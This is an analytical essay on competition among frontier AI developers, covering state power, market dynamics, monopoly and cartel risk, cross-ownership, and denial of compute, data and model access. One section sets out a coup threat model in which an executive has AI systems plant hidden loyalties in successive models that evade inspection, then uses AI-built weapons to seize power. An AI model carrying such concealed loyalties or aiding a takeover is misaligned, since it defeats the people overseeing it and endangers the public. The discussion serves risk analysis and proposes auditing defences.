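In 2026 testdrivenzen, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, made the argument from force against AI researchers. testdrivenzen thinks they picture the future as a contest between companies in which governments hardly matter. Some researchers join the company they consider most responsible, hoping it will win the race. But winning would not make anyone safe if another company could release a dangerous system a month later. The winner would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building one, which people in the field call a pivotal act. That would mean gaining control of every government, and testdrivenzen asks why anyone expects governments to allow it.

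The argument is strong against the idea that one company could win the rivalry alone. It is weaker against a company that works through its own government, which could do much to stop the company's rivals with export controls, treaties and threats. The argument also does not guarantee peace. A government that realises late that a company is about to become more powerful than the state may react with force, and other governments may do the same.

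Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, thought a state and a multinational company could end up in an AI arms race, and that both might then cut corners on safety. They added that "at this date" it seemed unlikely that an arms race involving a private corporation could lead directly to armed conflict. They gave this judgement in a single sentence, without a supporting argument, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It is reasonable to accept it for a race between two companies, since neither has an army. But their worry about safety applies to such a race as well, and a government could prevent all violence between companies and still not prevent an accident caused by haste.

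### Whether states can still do without the companies

For the argument from force to work, the state needs more than the only army. It has to find out about an attack in time and know who carried it out. It has to want to stop the attack, which it may not if it favours the attacker. It also has to be able to bear the loss if punishing a company interrupts the company's services.

The argument that governments will keep the rivalry ordinary is more convincing for armed attacks than for sabotage, because hacking is harder to notice. If a company secretly corrupts a rival's training data, the state may have nobody to arrest.

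The most serious objection is that states now depend on the companies. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Axios in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that Silicon Valley's power had come to rival a government's. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer gives the example of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine later wanted coverage extended to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, Musk refused, and Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. By 2025, Bremmer thought some owners had gone from avoiding the state to trying to capture it.

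However, failing to persuade Musk is different from being unable to compel him. The Defense Production Act lets the United States make companies put government orders first, and Bremmer does not describe any attempt to use it. Ukraine had no such power over an American company. The case is better evidence that small states depend on foreign owners than that the owners' home governments depend on them.

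A stronger example comes from the spring of 2026, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that officials feared misuse, but also that Anthropic had too little compute to serve new customers and the government at once. Officials had no legal power to block the expansion, and Anthropic could have refused, though that would have worsened relations. The government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon, yet the White House was reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos anyway. A government that wants to use a company's product this much will hesitate to shut the company down.

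But to punish an AI company, a state only needs to be able to do without that company, not all of them. A draft White House memo from the same weeks included an instruction for agencies to use several AI suppliers. This policy is realistic while five developers have roughly comparable compute, but it would stop being realistic if one company pulled far ahead or if all of them refused an order together.

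A state could also seize a company it cannot do without. It would get the data centres and the models, but the researchers who could improve those models might resign within months.

### The argument from markets

The broadest case for expecting ordinary competition comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, gives electricity, the car and the internet as examples. A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be important. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts because these tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

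The argument depends on a distinction between inventing something and getting people to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates new methods and capabilities from the products built on them, the early adoption of those products, and people's later adaptation to them. He sees a big gap between models and useful products. A hospital that buys a better model still has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. If that takes three years and a rival developer catches up in six months, the developer that was ahead at the start gains very little from its lead.

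In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Their thesis does not depend on models improving slowly, so rapid progress since then does not refute it. Rapid adoption would be better evidence against it. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and at least some of its customers cannot have needed years to adapt.

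Past leads in capability have been short. The company Arena ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 headed its ranking for most of a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google and xAI had also held first place, and OpenAI had regained it in between, so four companies had led within twelve months. The ranking measures which answers people like, not which model is best at research or hacking. It also covers only models that developers have put forward, and a company may have a better one it has not released.

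Short leads make sabotage a bad investment. Suppose that being ahead earns an owner an extra $20 billion a year and that a lead lasts six months. An attack that keeps a rival behind for that long is worth $10 billion. Suppose also that the attacker's company is worth $1 trillion and would lose everything, including the gain, if anyone found out. If *G* is the gain, *V* is the company's value and *p* is the chance of discovery, the attack pays only if (1 − *p*)*G* > *pV*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *V*), which is about 1% here. If a lead lasted five years, the gain would be $100 billion and the threshold would rise to about 9%. Short leads therefore deter sabotage even if policing is weak, provided that someone can catch and punish the attacker.

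The companies' investments in and contracts with one another give them a financial reason to avoid a fight. Transformer reports that Google put $10 billion into Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and may invest another $30 billion. Under a revised agreement, Microsoft will receive payments from OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and keep a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, while OpenAI may now also sell its products through Amazon and Google. Microsoft would lose money if Google crippled OpenAI, and Google would lose money if OpenAI crippled Anthropic. These ties make peace more likely but don't guarantee it. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and a company that relies on a rival's cloud gives that rival a way to hurt it.

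### Whether products stay interchangeable

In May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans told a conference that models were becoming commodities, products that customers buy mainly on price. He thought the leading laboratories' only protection from competitors was access to huge amounts of capital (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, customers can leave any owner who mistreats them, but only companies with a lot of money can compete for their business.

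Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, also doubt that holding large amounts of data protects a company from rivals. They argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, where models learn by attempting tasks, rather than to collect the most training data. A rival can build its own environments without access to anyone else's users, so data would be a weaker reason for conflict than the usual picture of a few companies holding everyone's records suggests. They note that the industry is highly innovative despite having only a few companies.

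Narayanan has since become less confident that models will remain commodities. In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), he and Akash Kapur, a fellow at New America, argued that the laboratories would probably escape this trap by selling finished products built on their models. They expect this to lock in customers and weaken competition. A bank that has built its daily work around one company's AI agents cannot easily switch to another's, even if the underlying models are equally good.

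Lock-in weakens the premise about close substitutes, but it does not by itself make rivalry in AI unusual. Companies have been locked into business software suppliers for decades, and those suppliers compete for new customers with discounts and lawsuits. Lock-in does make an early lead more valuable, because customers won during a six-month lead may stay for ten years.

### Whether leads stay short

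The strongest objection to the argument from markets is that it assumes that no lead will keep growing. A developer whose models do part of its research may improve them faster than its rivals can improve theirs, so that its lead grows. In the sabotage example, if the rival's lead would otherwise grow into dominance worth $3 trillion, stopping or overtaking the rival is also worth $3 trillion, and the attack pays at any chance of discovery below 75%. The four changes of leader up to early 2025 are weak evidence against this objection, because AI did much less of the work of building AI then.

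The argument also assumes that owners care mainly about money. An owner who would pay $20 billion to keep power from someone he considers dangerous, as in the earlier example, could add that sum to the gain from sabotage. With a six-month lead, this would raise the break-even chance of discovery from about 1% to about 3%, which is still low, so a fear of this size matters less than whether leads compound.

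But owners act on what they believe about a lead, and they can be wrong. By the time Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he had decided it would not succeed, yet after ChatGPT came out, Google was trying to catch up with it.

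## The view that one winner or a cartel is the greater danger

A third view treats rivalry between owners as a protection rather than a possible source of harm. Its supporters worry that one company could win outright, or that several could stop competing and act together. Power is still fairly widely spread, since no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Supporters of this view fear that advanced AI could change that.

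### How rivals protect the public

The simplest protection is a choice of suppliers. A hospital whose AI supplier triples its prices can move to another, at some cost. Governments can do the same. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, OpenAI was ready to take on classified work. This protection lasts only as long as a second company sells something about as good.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has examined what else would be lost if Western countries merged their AGI efforts into one (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024). Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a competitor's system secretly favours its maker, and a reason to publicise it. They also have to sell good products quickly and widely, so people outside the industry get powerful AI of their own. A president has limited time, so several companies cannot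 all become as entangled with the government as a single project could. Rules could make a single project behave in some of these ways, but it could abandon the rules once it was powerful, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

Forethought guesses that a merger would do more harm than good, but calls the overall balance "very unclear". Its argument mostly applies to a company that beats its competitors without merging, too. The public would lose the same alternatives, although the government might remain more independent of the winner.

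However, rivals do not watch each other impartially. OpenAI has a strong reason to tell investors about a flaw in Anthropic's accounts, but much less reason to publicise a practice that both companies share.

### Why fierce competition can end in monopoly

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, who studies technology and society at Cornell, explain why many competitors today may become one or two later. Their first reason is that a developer has to spend heavily to train a model before it has any customers, while serving each additional customer costs little. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. For the same training bill, a company with twice as many customers spends half as much per customer. The same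 model can also edit text, write software and answer medical questions, so its training cost is spread across many markets.

Suppose several companies have paid to train models that are hard to tell apart. In November 2024, for example, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Customers then choose on price, and the companies undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the models, leaving nothing to pay for training. Each company accepts the losses because it hopes to outlast the others and then raise its prices.

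Many digital platform markets began with one company. Others rushed in, and they all lost money for years until only one or a few survived to collect monopoly profits. Low prices and constant product launches are therefore consistent with both the early years of a future monopoly and a market that stays competitive.

The number of companies that can stay at the frontier depends on whether the cost of staying there grows faster than the market. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each company must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Six companies can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while that surplus only doubles, there is room for four companies after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, there is still room for six.

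Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether the market or spending on compute will grow faster. So far, at least one company's sales have kept up with its spending. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. But its operating losses also more than doubled, to over $8 billion, and some of its new customers presumably came from competitors, which doesn't enlarge the market.

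Feedback from users is a weaker reason to expect a monopoly in AI than it was for earlier platforms. A social network becomes more useful to a person when their friends join, but a chatbot user gains little when other people use it too. Conversations with users give a developer data for improving its model, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that companies that have fallen behind can catch up if each extra batch of data is worth much less than the one before. Habit may matter more, because many people never try a second chatbot.

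So far, high fixed costs have not kept out well-funded newcomers. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories whose models ranked above the original GPT-4 by November 2024, and Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But training a frontier model cost much less then, and fewer newcomers can afford it each year.

### When a lead of a few months becomes decisive

Critics of the argument from markets worry about a feedback loop in which a developer uses its AI to build better AI. Earlier platforms had nothing like this. Korinek and Vipra think it could keep widening a developer's lead as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

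The gap in ability between two companies can widen even if the second stays the same number of months behind. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI starts making its research ten times faster. In the next three months, it makes two and a half years of progress at the old pace. By the time the second company gets the same speed-up, the first company's lead has grown from three months of progress to more than two years. With only a twofold speed-up, the first company would make six months of progress in that time, which would hardly be decisive.

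The leading company must also make its temporary advantage last before its competitors catch up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging them as ways to do this. All of these take time, and a factory cannot deliver chips ten times faster just because the buyer's artificial researchers think that much faster. Experiments also need chips, so research may speed up much less than the number of artificial researchers suggests.

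Some developers are nevertheless betting on AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" in this way, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, thinks its position depends on closing the loop. It does little to show that the loop will close, since companies are expected to warn investors of everything that might go wrong.

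### How a small group could seize power

A monopoly on AI would be expensive for customers, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a much worse outcome, a coup by the head of a company or a government. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do all of their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

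The head of an AI company might stage a coup in the following way. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which pass it on to the generation after that, and no employee needs to know. The armed forces then buy weapons and robots that the company's AI has designed. Their inspectors miss the hidden loyalty because the company's AI is far more capable than the tools they use to check it. The chief executive then orders the weapons and robots to seize power. He may not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

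A chief executive could hack another company's military robots or build his own force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its work, takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones and takes over the capital.

All of this requires AI far beyond what exists today, and most of the routes also require armies to hand over much of their fighting to machines. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a certain signal appears, but Forethought thinks it would now be very hard to do this secretly in a leading company's main model. The factory scenario is the least convincing, because factories on that scale need land, electricity and many deliveries, and a government worried enough to break up the company would presumably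 be watching them.

The hidden-loyalty scenario is harder to dismiss, and it is the one where rivals make the most difference. If a second company has AI of similar quality, it can inspect the first company's models for the government or supply half of the weapons. Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely if only one project is at the frontier. It still sees a serious risk with several projects, because the head of any one of them, or a president with access to their models, might attempt a coup.

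### The price of a close race

Closely matched companies can check one another, but they also have less time to make their systems safe. A company with a one-year lead can spend six months testing a new model and still release it first, which a company with a two-week lead cannot do. Korinek and Vipra accept that efforts to keep the market competitive may conflict with safety, and that safety may then have to take priority.

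Competition can occasionally improve safety, because a developer may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or build a safer product if customers can tell the difference. But customers cannot easily judge whether a model has a hidden loyalty, or whether its maker could still control it after the next round of training.

People who hold the third view therefore cannot simply want the race to be as close as possible, and nobody knows how to keep the gap between companies at an ideal size. Some of Forethought's proposals would help whatever the size of the gap. Developers would train their models to obey the law even when the chief executive wants something else, let outside auditors search them for hidden loyalties, and give other people access to their strongest systems. These measures would provide some of the restraint that rivals provide now, but someone would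 have to make the leading company comply.

### The shares that rivals own in each other

Having several companies is little protection if they act as one. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more projects would reduce the danger of a single dominant one, but that a few projects could collude and bring much of it back. A cartel of AI companies might fix prices, divide up customers or jointly refuse a government's terms. (An agreement to slow down for the sake of safety would restrict competition too, but for a different purpose.)

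Large technology companies have colluded before. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and three others of agreeing not to poach one another's staff. They settled without admitting they had broken the law.

Companies can also compete less hard without any agreement if one owns part of another. This is now common in AI. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that these holdings were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Seven chip and cloud companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

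| Investor | Stakes in frontier developers | Other business with them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic; 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares | Rents computers to Anthropic, resells Claude, sells its own models |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic, including $10 billion of the new stock | Rents computers to Anthropic, resells Claude, sells its own models |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; part of the $26 billion purchase at Anthropic | Rents computers to both, resells their models, sells its own |
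| Nvidia | An investor in OpenAI; $10 billion of the new stock at Anthropic | Sells chips to most developers |

OpenAI tried to prevent this overlap in October 2024 by insisting that new investors, including Nvidia, not fund its competitors, according to Korinek and Vipra. Two years later, Nvidia and Microsoft had both invested in Anthropic.

The suppliers earn money from Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through them in 2025. Google can also make $30 billion of further funding depend on Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest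 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### How much shared ownership softens competition

Suppose Google can win a customer who would bring it $100 in profit, and there is a 50% chance that the customer would otherwise have brought Anthropic the same profit. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so as a shareholder it would lose $13.70 half of the time, or about $7 on average. The customer is therefore worth about $93 to Google, which will try slightly less hard to win them. In general, the customer is worth *m*(1 − *sd*) to Google, where *m* is the profit each company would make, *s* is Google's share of Anthropic, and *d* is the chance that the customer would otherwise have gone to Anthropic.

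Amazon has a larger interest. Its unconverted notes, like its shares, gain value when Anthropic's share price rises, so 23.8% is closer to its real stake. At that stake, the customer would be worth about $88 to Amazon. Fees and cloud contracts add to what Amazon and Google lose when Anthropic loses a customer. Even so, the effect is much weaker than in a cartel, where a company would count all of Anthropic's losses as its own and value the same customer at only $50.

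Google's stake in Anthropic also softens the rivalry on Google's side only. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it has as much reason as ever to take Google's customers. Nvidia may even benefit from stronger rivalry, because it sells more chips when developers try to outspend each other.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* confirms that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. But Google does not need a vote at Anthropic to compete less hard itself.

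The cloud companies' access to information about Anthropic may be a more serious problem than the shares. They can see its prices and commercial terms, according to Reuters, and the prospectus states that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest". Cartels usually break down because a member secretly cuts its prices, which would be difficult for Anthropic to do if Google handled the sale.

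Competition authorities have worried about these ties for years. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) named three risks, which Korinek and Vipra summarise. Companies might restrict rivals' access to essential inputs, use their strength in existing markets to distort the market for AI models, or extend their dominance through partnerships. That July the American, British and EU authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement.

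The authorities found less to act on when they examined particular deals. The CMA decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. These findings concern influence and possible harm, and none establishes that AI companies have colluded. They also predate Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic.

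The fear of a cartel and the fear of a single winner depend on opposite assumptions about how much a lead in AI matters. If a three-month lead can become a decisive advantage, a cartel would be fragile, because a member who secretly broke the agreement for three months could win everything. If leads stay short and give little advantage, a cartel is easier to maintain and a single winner is unlikely.

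### Whether a struggle and a single winner are one danger

People who expect a struggle for power can accept most of the case against a single winner and still think it supports their own view, because companies are most likely to fight when one of them is about to win. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might stop others from developing still more powerful AI "through sabotage, persuasion or force". It calls this speculative, but if a rival believes this, it has a reason to attack first, while it still can. Even a high chance of being caught would not deter the rival in the earlier sabotage example. Ordinary competition could then give way to a desperate fight, and then to rule by one company.

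The companies that are behind would have to know how far behind they are, though. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, so rivals might learn of the leader's progress too late to respond. Rivals could also overestimate the leader and attack it unnecessarily.

Owning shares in a rival might make platform owners less desperate. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and would presumably be worth much more if Anthropic won. That would console an owner who wants money, but not one who fears what the winner will do with its power, because the shares carry no votes.

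The three views part on five questions:

1. Can owners deny each other data, compute and access? If a company can always find another supplier, exclusion is a poor weapon and a monopoly is hard to keep.
2. Why would rivals fight when a settlement would cost them less? People who trust markets expect them to settle. People who fear a cartel are afraid of exactly that.
3. When did powerful private rivals in the past use force, and when did they settle? Present-day owners have never had the chance to fight a war, so their restraint proves little.
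4. Do governments restrain the owners, or do they become what the owners fight over? A company that cannot defeat a state may still be able to win its help against a competitor.
5. How could rivalry between companies lead to catastrophe? Violence is one possibility, but haste could cause an accident without any fighting, and a company could win peacefully and then abuse its power.

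## Whether owners can deny each other data, compute and access

An owner can hurt a rival by withholding data, compute or access only if the rival cannot find a replacement in time. Whether the owner controls a real chokepoint therefore depends on how long the rival needs to find a replacement, how much more the replacement costs, and how much the owner loses by refusing.

Suppose a developer rents chips from a rival, gets three months' notice to leave, and needs twelve months to find other chips. It is short of chips for nine months. If the shortage costs it $1 billion a month in profit and a third of that goes to the chips' owner, the owner gains $3 billion. But if the chips then stand idle for two months, at $1.5 billion a month in lost rent, the owner loses as much as it gained. If the developer could find other chips within three months, the refusal would only cost the owner money. An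 owner that fears what a rival would do with power might accept that loss, but it cannot do much damage to a company that can quickly buy elsewhere.

### Compute that rivals rent to one another

OpenAI and Anthropic seem vulnerable to being denied compute because other companies own nearly all the machines they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave in 2026. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers, which have their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

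Yet rivals often rent compute to one another. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google, and Google rents compute from SpaceX. Even open hostility has not prevented such deals. In February 2026 Musk called the behaviour of Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and by May his company had agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre.

SpaceX's two contracts with rivals have similar terms:

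| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | About 325,000 under the terms of June 2026, more since | About 110,000 |
| Rent | $1.25 billion a month at first; about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December 2026 | $920 million a month from October 2026 |
| Runs until | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Who may end it | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |

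The terms for Anthropic come from the two companies' filings, which are compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The terms for Google come from Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) and the Dallas Express. If SpaceX had failed to deliver the chips by the end of September, Google could also have ended the deal immediately after a one-month grace period.

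Musk has said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short lease. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would lose the first part of this capacity in April. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If it had no replacement on order when notice came, it could therefore be short for 9 to 15 months, longer than most leads at the frontier have lasted. The gap would probably be smaller because Anthropic has already ordered a lot of other capacity for 2027. But much of the capacity it has ordered for later depends on suppliers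 finding financing, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts these conditional commitments, together with those that one side can still cancel, at $213.8 billion, nearly all of which Anthropic expects to pay after September 2027.

The rent to SpaceX alone, at $3.1 billion a month, would nearly match Anthropic's average monthly spending on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026.

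Replacing the chips at short notice would also be expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term agreements in that quarter, and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under long contracts. In the same quarter, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion. Neither company's filing connects the two sums. If they are largely the same money, Anthropic bought most of its short-term compute from the supplier that might cut it off, and the purchase is little evidence that it could quickly find chips elsewhere.

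SpaceX would also have something to lose, since Anthropic provided 34.5% of its revenue in the quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to make this sound easy, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic. If it is right, a compute owner can refuse a customer with little loss during a shortage, which is when refusal hurts the customer most.

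The deals are weak evidence of goodwill. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1, the data centre it first rented to Anthropic, to its other sites (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceX therefore could not use the machines there well for its own Grok models. At their original prices, the contracts with Anthropic and Google could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX could become less interested in renting to a rival if it learned to use the machines itself.

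In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Neither side had given notice by the middle of the month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

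Anthropic is trying to make it harder for suppliers to cut off its computing power. It built software that moves work between four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can replace one kind with another. Its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, unlike those with SpaceX. It is also leasing chips directly and having partners house them, which shifts some of its dependence from rivals to companies that do not sell AI models. But it still depends partly on Google, because its largest lease, about $161 billion in rent, is with the chip company Broadcom for chips that Google helped design.

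One hostile cloud provider could therefore cause a large developer months of trouble and a lot of expense, but putting the developer out of business would probably take several providers acting together. Smaller cloud companies make this harder, and Epoch AI counts at least dozens that focus on AI.

The tightest bottleneck is chip manufacturing, further up the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. Any developer would need at least several years to replace it. But TSMC does not compete with its customers, so it has little reason to harm one of them to help another. A platform owner that gained control of TSMC would be much more dangerous to its rivals than any company that rents them cloud computing.

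### Which data a company can keep to itself

Any developer can collect or buy most of the text used to train models. Data held by only one company is mostly records of behaviour, including chatbot conversations, and private archives, such as email and a company's internal messages. Contracts and privacy law limit what a platform may do with the archives it stores.

Search logs are the clearest example of data that a rival cannot replace. In the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google gathered as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years. A rival cannot close such a gap with money alone, because it collects this data only when people use its search engine.

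In 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results to improve ChatGPT, and Google refused. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was still years away from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. The refusal was an obstacle, but ChatGPT still grew quickly with search results from another supplier.

In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of parts of its search index, along with some of the data it collects on how people respond to results. Google does not have to share its advertising data. It must also sell competitors search results for a limited period, so that they can serve users while they build their own systems. To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search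 to AI chatbots.

Under this remedy, a court can force Google to share the search logs its competitors need, but the process is slow. Google appealed in January 2026, more than five years after the government sued, and asked to withhold the data until the appeal was over. Competitors would also get only a one-time copy of the index, which would start to go out of date immediately.

Posts on sites such as Reddit and X fall in between. Anyone can read many of them, but the site can make bulk copying difficult. Reddit has chosen to sell access to more than one buyer. Google reportedly agreed in early 2024 to pay it about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a deal that May. News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, made a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. These prices are small compared with the cost of compute. At its rate in the third quarter of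 2026, Anthropic would spend $60 million on compute in little more than half a day.

Owners who tried to stop others from copying public pages have had mixed results in court:

- Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects web pages for its customers, and lost the main claim in January 2024. The judge found that Meta's terms of use did not forbid collecting public pages without logging in.
- X also sued Bright Data. In May 2024 a judge dismissed its original complaint, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.
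- Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 and the AI search company Perplexity that October, in both cases for taking posts without a licence.
- Google sued SerpApi, a company that copies its search results and resells them, in December 2025.

Copyright makes data more expensive but does not necessarily make it unavailable. In a suit by authors, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, a large sum but one that a company of its size can pay.

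Private archives are harder to reach. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other software companies from copying and storing customers' messages in bulk. Glean, which sells a search tool for companies' internal documents, could still query Slack each time a user searched, but could no longer keep its own index of the messages. This is a serious handicap for a company like Glean, but a frontier developer would lose much less because it can train a model without Slack messages.

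Withholding data therefore puts rivals at a serious disadvantage in search and advertising, where records of users' behaviour are the product's main advantage, but does little to hinder rivals training general models. It could hinder them more if developers came to depend on records of people doing skilled work, most of which are private.

### When owners refused access

An owner can also refuse to sell a rival its AI models, or keep the rival's product off its platform. Several large companies have done one or the other since 2025.

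In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up that made coding software and that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was also short of compute. Windsurf turned to other companies that hosted Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of a Google model. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

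At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models was standard practice, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The cutoff did not stop OpenAI from releasing its next big model, GPT-5, about a week later.

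SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool, for $60 billion in August 2026. Cursor let its users choose between models from several developers, including OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI argued in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Musk's businesses had a record of breaking contracts, and said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision, because it sells Codex, a competing coding tool.

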